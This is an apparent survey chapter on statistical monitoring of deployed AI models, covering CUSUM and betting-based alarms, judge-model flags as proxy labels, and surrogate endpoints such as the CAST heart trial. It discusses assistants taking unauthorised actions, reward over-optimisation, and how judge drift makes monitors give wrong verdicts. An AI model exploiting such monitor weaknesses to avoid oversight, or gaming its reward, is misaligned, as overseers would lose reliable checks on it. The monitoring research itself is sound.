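A stream can change without getting worse. An assistant may start receiving more questions in Spanish, for instance, and answer them just as well. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argued that an alarm should respond only to harmful changes. Their method tracks the risk, which is the average of a chosen loss (for example, the share of bad sessions). The loss must be bounded, but the operator doesn't need to know its distribution before or after the change.

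The method works in four steps:

1. From labelled cases collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound on the original risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the largest increase in risk that does not justify an alarm.
3. After each newly labelled case, update a lower confidence bound on the risk in deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

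The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so the monitor can safely check it after every case. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions before deployment were bad. The upper bound on the original risk is then about 1.8%, and a tolerance of one percentage point puts the alarm line at 2.8%. If 5% of sessions are now bad, an ordinary lower bound, valid for a single look, takes about 300 sessions to reach that line. A bound that is valid at every look takes longer. The method is therefore slower than CUSUM, which takes 158 sessions, but it doesn't require the operator to specify the two rates exactly.

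Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network trained to read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only one of the distortions they applied to the images, moving the digit within the frame, consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, though it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that checked only whether the images had been altered could correctly have raised an alarm in every case.

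When the risk can drift over time, the method tests the average risk since deployment began, so a long good period again delays detection. If 10,000 sessions at a 1% bad rate come before a change to 5%, the true average does not pass 2.8% until more than 8,000 further sessions have passed. To avoid this delay, the operator can start a new test at every session and raise an alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that, by a result of Lorden's, the average time between false alarms is at least 1/δ sessions if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ. Setting δ to 0.1% therefore keeps the average at 1,000 sessions or more.

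The method also needs true labels for at least some cases, although they may arrive late. Monitoring with few labels is a separate problem.

### Betting that something has changed

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, replaced the average since deployment with a test of whether the risk exceeds a fixed limit at any time. Their evidence is a gambler's wealth, which each new case multiplies by

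1 + λ × (loss − limit)

where λ sets the size of the bet and can depend only on past cases. In the running example, the loss is 1 for a bad session and 0 for a good one, and the limit is 0.01. With λ = 4.04, a bad session multiplies the wealth by 5 and a good one by 0.96, exactly as in the earlier game. However, the gambler can also change λ as she learns, and the risk can shift in any way.

Timans and colleagues run a separate game for each setting the operator might use, such as each possible cut-off for flagging an outlier. If the risk under a setting exceeds the limit, that game should eventually reject the setting. The false-alarm guarantee covers each setting separately, so it doesn't protect an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting currently looks best. Each game also has only one stake, so losses during a long acceptable period can delay a later alarm.

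Text is harder to monitor because it can change in many ways, so the operator has to decide what to measure. A narrow measure may miss an unexpected change, while a broad one may be slow to detect any particular change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler choose what to measure as she goes. Before each new text, she uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed and picks a function that should give high scores to texts produced after that change. Her return is the new text's score minus the average score of a set of texts from before the change. As in the argument for CUSUM, she receives a new unit at every step, so raising an alarm when her total wealth reaches 1,000 would give an average of at least 1,000 texts between false alarms.

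This guarantee is exact only if she knows the true average score from before the change. Zhou and colleagues proved that it holds approximately for large calibration sets, and 30 texts were enough in their experiments. She must choose her function without looking at the calibration set, because otherwise she could choose one that happens to give those texts low scores.

One test of the method used restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest adaptive monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and the monitor soon settled on whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It detected the change almost as fast as a monitor given the true difference. A fixed monitor for ambiance was slow, apparently because its short sample texts represented the concept poorly.

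Zhou and colleagues also monitored notes that an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists at a San Francisco hospital, before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones. But many of the rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes. The monitors had correctly detected a change that didn't need fixing, which is the kind of alarm Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted to avoid. Their method would not raise an alarm here, but it would require someone to label the quality of the notes.

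### A learned CUSUM for hallucinations

A change can also happen within a single answer, when a language model that has been summarising a document accurately starts to make things up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens pass between the first invented token and the alarm. The test used 2,700 generated texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the texts contained at least one.

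The likelihood ratio for each token is unknown, so Itkin trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the text in order and carries information forward, to estimate the probability that each token is hallucinated. The logarithm of the odds, minus a reference value, then serves as the CUSUM step. The reference value is halfway between the averages for faithful and hallucinated tokens, so the total tends to fall on the former and rise on the latter. With thresholds that gave an average of 100 faithful tokens between false alarms, the results were:

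| Detector | Delay among the onsets it caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token, no accumulation | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token, no accumulation | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The last detector was the fastest but missed the most onsets. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

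The false-alarm limit was also lenient. A typical text has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of texts without hallucinations would trigger at least one alarm. The network's scores for neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so false alarms probably cluster in fewer texts. Even so, Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of texts without hallucinations would require a false-alarm rate per token about 100 times lower.

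Itkin also separated the benefit of a better score from the benefit of adding up evidence, which the comparisons of e-valuator with fixed thresholds had not done. The better score mattered more. The learned CUSUM beat the linear detector by 19 tokens, of which about 13 came from the nonlinear score and 4 to 5 from adding up evidence. The remaining 2 came from the network's use of earlier text and could be due to chance.

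According to Itkin, the shortest delay possible in theory is about 1.3 tokens. This figure is a rough guide, because the formula behind it is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. In the running example, the same formula gives a minimum delay of 270 sessions for a rule that actually takes 158.

### Rules tuned on one model and used on another

Itkin trained and tested the detectors on the same collection, and expects their ranking, but not the exact delays, to carry over to other texts. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens when a rule is applied to a different model. In 100-turn dialogues, a model had to track something such as a budget or a warehouse's stock, and every turn had an exact right answer. The model received a correct summary of the situation at each turn, so its accuracy changed mainly with the difficulty of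 the questions, which followed a fixed schedule.

Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected the scheduled change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The rule used the share of correct answers, so a poor proxy can't explain the low detection rates.

The rule failed partly because it averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. After seeing these results, Şenol built a version that compared each answer with the first 30 turns. It caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. But it raised alarms in 3 of 12 Llama dialogues that had no scheduled change, compared with none of 12 for GPT-4o-mini, on which Şenol had set its threshold. With so few dialogues, a difference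 that large in this direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

A single dialogue also provides little evidence. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor watching one 100-turn dialogue had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy only if the fall was about 50 percentage points, whereas the real drops were between 10 and 30. Combining six dialogues at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. To detect a slow decline, an operator should pool evidence across many sessions, as in the running example.

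Pooling does not help without a period of acceptable behaviour to compare with. When the models received the full conversation instead of a correct summary, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The decline began immediately, so any baseline taken from the dialogue would have included it.

The two studies differ in almost every respect, so they don't show whether learned rules transfer better or worse than hand-made ones. Itkin's result shows how well CUSUM can work when its score and threshold come from the same kind of data as the test. Şenol's result shows that an operator can't assume either the score or the threshold will suit a new model. The formula for W stays the same, but the operator needs to re-estimate the normal rate from the new system's acceptable sessions. Şenol also recommends checking that a detector can raise an alarm on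 streams of the intended length, which an operator could do by inserting a known change.

Estimating the normal rate precisely takes many labels. If 10 of 1,000 labelled sessions are bad, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the rule with a cut-off of 6.9 would raise a false alarm every few thousand sessions instead of every 70,000.

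## What does an error guarantee mean when the measurement is a proxy?

The calculations with labelled sessions have so far assumed that the labels are correct. In the running example, nobody can see which sessions contain an unauthorised action, so the operator has only the judge model's flags. A test on the flags can have the error rates it was designed for and still give the wrong verdict on the assistant, because those error rates assume a particular relationship between flags and behaviour.

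### What the guarantee covers

A calibrated rule limits the rate of alarms among cases labelled acceptable. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, another model supplied the labels, so a 5% limit applies to the solutions that this model accepts. If the labelling model makes mistakes, the real false-alarm rate can be lower or higher than 5%.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 past runs, of which 900 are acceptable, and sets a cut-off that allows alarms on 5% of the runs labelled acceptable. If the labeller wrongly passes 30 of the bad runs, 930 runs are labelled acceptable and, ignoring small-sample corrections, the cut-off allows 46 alarms among them. The 30 bad runs probably have the lowest scores, so they account for 30 of these alarms and leave 16 for runs that really are acceptable. The real false-alarm rate is then 16/900, or 1.8%, and the rule detects fewer bad runs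 than it could at the intended 5%.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the labeller fails 45 acceptable runs because they look odd, and the verifier gives them low scores for the same reason. The group labelled acceptable shrinks to 855, and the cut-off allows 42 false alarms among them. In deployment the rule will also stop the odd-looking runs, so the real false-alarm rate is (42 + 45)/900, or 9.7%, although the rate in the calibration data would still be 5%.

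The guarantee also applies only to the population the calibration cases came from. In Gao's AgentDojo test, changing the user tasks within one benchmark was enough to produce false-alarm rates of nearly 20% when the limit was 10%.

### Random errors cost time

In the running example, the judge flags 4.76% of an acceptable assistant's sessions and 7.8% of an unacceptable one's. Wald's test can use these rates in place of the 1% and 5% for true labels. With the same targets as before (5% false alarms, 10% missed detections), the boundaries stay at 2.89 and −2.25, but the steps are much smaller:

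- flag: log(0.078/0.0476) = +0.4939
- no flag: log(0.922/0.9524) = −0.03244

A flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.64, whereas a session known to be bad multiplied it by 5. If the assistant is unacceptable, the average step is

0.078 × 0.4939 − 0.922 × 0.03244 = 0.0086

The expected total at the end of the test is still 2.38, so the test takes about 276 sessions on average, compared with 58 for true labels. If the assistant is acceptable, the test takes about 270 sessions instead of 81. As before, these figures ignore overshoot.

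Most of the delay comes from false flags. Good sessions are so common that even a 4% error rate on them produces almost half of an unacceptable assistant's flags. The table shows how the judge's two error rates affect the length of the test when the assistant is unacceptable:

| Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Average sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 58 |
| 80% | 0% | 72 |
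| 80% | 1% | 123 |
| 100% | 4% | 185 |
| 80% | 4% | 276 |

An operator with time to improve the judge should reduce false flags first, because lowering their rate from 4% to 1% saves more sessions than catching every bad session would.

The judge's errors only slow the test down here because they occur independently across sessions, at known and constant rates. The test already accounts for them, so it still meets its error targets of 5% and 10%, but it needs nearly five times as much data.

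### Systematic errors give the wrong verdict

Now suppose the judge's false-positive rate rises from 4% to 7.1% while the assistant's behaviour stays the same. This could happen if users began to give the assistant more work that involves deleting files with permission, and the judge often mistook it for unauthorised deletion. The share of sessions flagged becomes

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.071 × 0.99 = 7.8%

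This is the rate set in the test for an unacceptable assistant, so the test raises an alarm about 90% of the time. The opposite error is also possible. If bad actions become harder to recognise and the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 19%, the judge flags 0.19 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95, or 4.75%, of the sessions of an assistant with 5% bad sessions. The test then accepts that assistant about 95% of the time.

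| True share of bad sessions | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | All sessions flagged | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 4% | 4.8% | Accept |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 7.8% | Alarm |
| 1% | 80% | 7.1% | 7.8% | Alarm (wrong) |
| 5% | 19% | 4% | 4.8% | Accept (wrong) |

Running more sessions does not correct for the higher false-positive rate. If the operator tightens both error targets to 1%, the test takes about 520 sessions instead of 276, and it wrongly fails the acceptable assistant 99% of the time instead of 90%. An e-process on the flags does even worse, because the higher rate produces more flags than it allows for. It is certain to reach the cut-off of 20 eventually and fail the acceptable assistant, after about 350 sessions on average.

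Even a much smaller drift causes many more false alarms. If the false-positive rate rises only from 4% to 5%, the false-alarm rate of Wald's test rises from about 5% to about 25%. Each extra percentage point of false positives looks like an extra 1.3 points of bad sessions, and the test is designed to detect a difference of only four points.

The rates may also have been wrong from the start. Suppose the operator measured the 4% on 300 good sessions, of which the judge flagged 12. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. This error comes from sampling noise in the calibration set, but it is systematic in deployment because the calculation uses the same wrong number for every session. To know the rate to within one percentage point, the operator would need about 1,500 good sessions.

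The operator cannot tell from the flags alone whether the assistant or the judge has become worse. They observe only the share of sessions flagged, which depends on the bad rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, all unknown. A CUSUM rule would correctly detect that flags had become more common, but the operator would still need true labels for some sessions to find out why.

Lenders face the same difficulty even though they have far more data. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They used whether the borrower defaulted as the label and treated it as a proxy for credit risk. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but the default rate had risen from 15.6% to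 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities no longer matched it. Shifting all the predictions by one constant removed most of the mismatch.

With so many loans, chance cannot explain a rise of that size, but Shoeibi and colleagues could not identify its cause from the available data. To test how large a change their checks could detect, they used a known rule to alter the labels in three versions, changing 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of them. The checks responded only to the larger changes, so the researchers do not rule out a subtler change in what the label means.

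### Certifying the most common answer

Some methods are designed to certify a quantity other than the desired one. A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, and a common remedy is to take the most frequent answer. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) presents a rule for when to stop asking. The rule certifies an answer as dominant, meaning that the model would give it more than half of the time.

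The rule runs a separate betting game for each answer, starting when the answer first appears. The null hypothesis is that the model gives this answer at most half the time. The gambler's wealth grows with each response that agrees with the answer and shrinks with each one that doesn't, by the same formula as in the monitor of Timans and colleagues, with a limit of 0.5. The rule certifies an answer as dominant when its wealth reaches a cut-off, which is higher for answers that appeared later. If the overall error limit is 10%, the cut-off is 20 for the first answer, 60 for the second and 120 for the third. The rising cut-offs divide the error limit among all possible answers, so the chance of ever certifying an answer that isn't dominant is at most 10%, however many different answers the model gives.

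A reward model, which is trained to score the quality of responses, helps choose the bets. Its scores affect how fast the wealth grows but can't invalidate the certificate. When the bets are well chosen, the wealth reaches 20 after about 8 responses if the model being tested gives the answer 90% of the time, and after about 150 if it gives the answer 60% of the time.

None of this depends on whether the answer is right. If the model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, the rule certifies the mistake after about 8 responses. More sampling can average out random variation between responses, but not a systematic error such as a misconception that most of them share.

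Singh and Chowdhury measured both kinds of error on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a small Qwen model and allowing up to 512 responses per problem. The rule certified an answer to 65.2% of the problems. Across all the error limits they tried, at most 0.4% of the certified answers weren't dominant in the full 512 responses. But only 94.5% of the certified answers were correct. About 18 of the 326 were wrong, and almost all of those must have been mistakes the model makes most of the time.

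Dominance was still a useful proxy for correctness. The method as a whole was right on 78.0% of problems, which implies that it was right on only about 47% of those where it certified nothing. The relationship varied with the budget, though. With a budget of 24 responses and the same error limit for dominance, 99.2% of the certified answers were correct. A larger budget presumably allowed the rule to certify answers to harder problems, where the model's responses were more divided and the majority answer was less likely to be correct.

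A second method guarantees something even further from correctness. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares a model with a deliberately weakened version of itself, such as one without the retrieved documents. The evidence statistic grows when the full model is much more confident in its next token than the weakened one. The rule stops generation when enough of this "information lift" has built up, and is meant to limit how often that happens too early. In the experiments, a stop counted as too early if the answer at that point was incomplete or differed from the one the model would have reached by continuing.

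On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule stopped too early 8.3% of the time, within its limit of 10%, but only 76.8% of its answers were correct. A simpler rule, which stopped when a calculator-based check approved the answer, had no formal guarantee but was right 89.2% of the time, although it used about 40% more tokens. The gap was similar on questions that combine facts from several articles, at 68.9% against 85.6%. An operator who wants correct answers would do better with the simpler rule.

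The guarantee also depended on tuning. The method estimates averages and variances as it runs, and Shihab and colleagues inflate these estimates for safety. Without the inflation, the rule stopped too early 12.4% of the time. The tests used GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer systems. The paper clearly states the scope of its certificate and recommends using the method as a first filter alongside other checks.

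### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have, because the outcomes they care about often take a long time to observe. A trial that measures survival may need too many patients and take too long to be practical, so researchers use surrogate endpoints such as tumour response instead (Berger, 2004, *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*).

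Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using the word "surrogate". A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice this requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

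If a doctor already knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast.

Correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is a much weaker condition. Suppose that among untreated heart patients, 8% of those with an irregular heartbeat die within a year, compared with 2% of those without one. A drug restores a regular heartbeat in everybody who takes it. If the irregular heartbeat causes the extra deaths, mortality among treated patients falls from 8% to 2%. If scarring of the heart causes both the irregular heartbeat and the extra deaths, mortality stays at 8%. If scarring is the cause and the drug also kills a further 5% of patients in some other way, mortality rises to 13%. Untreated patients show the same fourfold difference in risk in all three cases.

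Prentice's condition distinguishes these cases. In the second and third, 8% and 13% of treated patients with a regular heartbeat die, compared with 2% of untreated patients with the same heartbeat, so the treatment still matters after the surrogate is known. But checking this requires data on deaths among treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A study that finds no remaining effect may also have been too small to detect one. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are hard to verify, and that the practical version matches Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are yes-or-no. A surrogate that passes for one treatment can be trusted for others only if they act through the same pathway.

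A surrogate such as heart rhythm is supposed to lie between the treatment and the outcome, whereas a judge's flag comes after the behaviour it measures. The condition is therefore reversed for the judge, and a session's chance of being flagged must depend only on whether the session is bad, not on which version of the assistant produced it or who was using it. The two drifts in the running example violated this condition.

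The third case above, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome, is known as the surrogate paradox. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a real example, a trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks the drug lorcainide and 47 a placebo. Six weeks later, severe rhythm disturbances affected 8% of the lorcainide patients still available for measurement, compared with 38% of the placebo patients. Nine patients on lorcainide had died, and one on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, and added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

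The proxy also left out the patients who had died. Only 24 of the 48 lorcainide patients had a recording at six weeks, compared with 34 of the 47 on placebo. If the patients with the worst disturbances were the most likely to die, their deaths would have made the drug look better at controlling the heartbeat than it was.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A larger trial settled the question for encainide and flecainide, two drugs that doctors were already prescribing widely. Patients who have frequent premature beats from the lower chambers of the heart after a heart attack are about four times as likely to die. The drugs suppress these beats very effectively. Many doctors therefore believed that they must save lives, although earlier trials had not shown it, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

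The trial, known as CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987 and included a third drug, moricizine. Its planners intended to randomise 4,400 patients, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. Every patient first tried one or more of the drugs. The design favoured the drugs because only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% could enter the main trial, where they received either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by 30 March 1989 had passed this test.

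The investigators used deaths as their endpoint. If they had used the premature beats, a sequential test could have ended almost at once in the drugs' favour, with its false-alarm rate properly controlled. An independent board reviewed the results at intervals, using alpha-spending boundaries of the kind Lan and DeMets had developed. Before seeing any results, the board asked for a boundary for harm in addition to the one for benefit, though its members did not expect to need it.

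| Review | Sudden or arrhythmic deaths and arrests, drug | Placebo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 | Continue |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 | Stop both drugs |
| Final count, encainide and flecainide | 43 of 755 | 16 of 743 | |

In September 1988 the board saw the two groups labelled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". There had been 22 deaths, about 5% of the number expected by the end, and the board decided it was too early to act and did not ask which group was which. The results had already crossed the boundary for harm, with 19 deaths in the group taking the drugs and 3 in the other. If the drugs had made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven against them would have been about 0.04%.

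That figure was too alarming, because some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. A later search showed that 22 patients in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group had died by then. That split still looked bad but would not have crossed the boundary, and the same probability for it is about 2.5%. Seven of the ten placebo deaths had been missing from the database, compared with three of the 22 drug deaths. Even a count of deaths can therefore be a biased proxy while reports are incomplete. DeMets and Friedman point out that if the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been in an awkward position once the missing reports arrived.

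By April 1989 the trend had grown stronger, and the search for missing reports had confirmed it. Of the patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 of 730 (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The board stopped both drugs after 15% of the expected events had occurred. In the final data, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

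Moricizine continued in a second trial. In the first trial, every patient had received a drug during the run-in period, so there was no way to tell whether the drugs caused the deaths that occurred then. The second trial randomised patients to moricizine or placebo during the two-week run-in as well. The board stopped this trial in July 1991. The final count for the run-in was 17 deaths or cardiac arrests among 665 patients on moricizine and three among 660 without it. The trial would have missed this harm if it had selected patients by the proxy before starting to count.

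Drug-company databases covering more than 3,000 patients on encainide and flecainide had shown no sign of the danger either, according to an early article on the results, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Heart patients sometimes die whatever their treatment, so without a comparison group each death could look like the result of the disease.

Evidence on the true outcome solves the proxy problem only for the population it came from. Most CAST patients had had a recent heart attack, and few had received the procedures to restore blood flow that later became common. The *Preliminary report* said it was unknown whether the findings applied to other kinds of patients. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and to other forms of heart disease, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they did so without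 relevant data.

### Stopping before a proxy is over-optimised

A proxy can also go wrong because somebody is trying to improve it. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, to earn more of a numerical reward that is usually a proxy for what the developers want. Training may at first improve both the reward and performance on the true objective, then keep raising the reward while performance on the true objective gets worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

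*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping the training before that can happen. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes the policy a point in a many-sided shape containing all possible policies. The proxy reward and the true reward are directions in this space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies identically.

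Training starts by moving in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, this also increases the true reward. When the path reaches a wall of the shape, it turns and follows the wall, and with each further turn the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. By then, the true reward may be falling.

Suppose the path currently runs at an angle φ to the proxy, and the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side, at an angle of φ + θ to the path. It starts to fall if this exceeds 90°. Since the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to the cosine of φ, the developers can detect the danger from the proxy alone. The rule is to stop before the first update for which

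proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × (greatest possible proxy gain per unit of distance)

With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its greatest possible rate, and with θ = 10°, when it is rising at less than 17% of that rate.

Although the rule looks like a fixed threshold on a score, its guarantee involves no error probability. If θ is a correct bound, the true reward never falls during training, whichever of the permitted directions it lies in. The bound plays the same role as the judge's error rates in the running example, and it has to come from outside the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward. If θ is smaller than the real angle, the rule may in the worst case give no protection, whereas a θ that is too large only stops training earlier than necessary.

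The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states. They generated both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle between them, which developers of a real system could not. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule made the agents lose between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, and the loss was smaller when the angle was small. Stopping early could not have helped in the four-fifths of cases where the true reward would not have fallen anyway. The rule therefore suits situations in which a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. It also needs the distance between policies, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large systems.

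Language models show a similar pattern. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already found that true performance rose and then fell as they optimised language models against a learned reward, and that the fall was gentler with larger reward models. Singh and Chowdhury give more recent figures for best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 71.4% with 32 answers and 69.8% with 512. That difference of eight problems could be due to chance, but using sixteen times as much computing did not improve accuracy.

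When the reward was combined with a vote among the answers, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.8% over the same range. A single strange response with a high score counts for less in a vote, so this change to the evidence statistic made heavy sampling safer without any stopping rule. The choice of reward model mattered more. With one called FsfairX, the highest-scoring of 24 answers was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a single answer chosen without any reward model. The highest reward among the answers cannot fall as more are added, so the proxy would have shown steady progress throughout.

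## Does an accurate alarm mean that intervening will help?

Suppose the judge in the running example could flag a session while the assistant was still working, with the same error rates as before. Of every 10,000 sessions with an acceptable assistant, 100 are bad, and the judge flags 80 of these. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 good sessions. So only 80 of the 476 flagged sessions, or 16.8%, are bad.

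This 16.8% is the judge's precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that are bad. If 5% of sessions are bad, the same judge has a precision of 51%. As the assistant improves and bad sessions become rarer, a larger share of interventions disturb sessions in which nothing was wrong.

An operator who interrupts every flagged session interrupts about five good sessions for each bad one. If an interruption is as likely to spoil a good session as to prevent the harm in a bad one, this policy does more good than harm only if preventing the harm matters more than about five times as much as avoiding a spoiled session.

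### When does an intervention pay?

In practice these two probabilities differ. Let the recovery rate be the share of correctly flagged units that the intervention puts right, and the disruption rate the share of wrongly flagged units that it spoils. Then

average gain per alarm = precision × recovery rate × value of a recovery − (1 − precision) × disruption rate × cost of a disruption − price of the intervention

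The price covers whatever the operator pays each time, such as a reviewer's wages. If it is negligible, the intervention pays when

(recovery rate × value of a recovery) / (disruption rate × cost of a disruption) > (1 − precision) / precision

In the running example, the right-hand side is 4.95. If a recovery and a disruption matter equally, an interruption that recovers 50% of the bad sessions it reaches and disrupts 10% of the good ones just breaks even.

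A false-alarm limit like the one Chen and colleagues build into their learned rules restricts how many good runs an intervention can spoil, but it doesn't guarantee that any failing runs will recover. A rule could catch every failing run and still not raise any agent's success rate if nothing the operator does after the alarm can save those runs.

### Good predictions, worse results

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave agents a monitor that predicts failure well and measured whether the agents then failed less often. The monitor, or critic, was a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) that estimated at each step how likely the run was to fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA (questions that require web browsing and other tools), and labelled each run by its final outcome. On tasks held out of training, the critic had an AUROC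 of 0.94.

The critic intervened when its estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%. In the rollback version, the system undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. In the warning version, the action went ahead, but the agent received a message that it might be heading for failure and should reconsider. The researchers tested each version with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, which made four variants. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

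They tested three agents on HotpotQA, GAIA and ALFWorld. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household robot, and the critic was not trained on it. The table gives each agent's success rate alone and with the best of the four variants.

| Agent | HotpotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
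| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

No variant improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost about 26 and 30 percentage points. The warning produced the only statistically significant gain, 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld. Vasudev and colleagues treat that figure as a sign of the effect's direction, because the test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

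### The recovery and disruption condition

To explain the results, Vasudev and colleagues compare runs of the same task with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and d the share of the agent's successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when

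p > d / (r + d)

This is the earlier condition with equal stakes and no price. Here r and d cover all tasks, including those without an alarm. So r combines the critic's power with the recovery rate, and d combines the critic's false-alarm rate with the disruption rate.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time alone. Intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the cut-off is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is above the cut-off, the critic should help. It was more than four times as likely to spoil a success as to rescue a failure, but there were so few successes to spoil that the pilot still showed a gain:

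0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying any intervention. The pilot has to run each task with and without the intervention, because nobody can see how an interrupted run would have ended.

The share of all tasks recovered is p × r and the share disrupted is (1 − p) × d, so p exceeds the cut-off exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. Using this condition as a forecast assumes that deployment will resemble the pilot, and a small pilot is weak support for that assumption. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If the critic made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. A pilot of this size is large enough to detect a 26-point loss but too small to confirm a 3-point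 gain.

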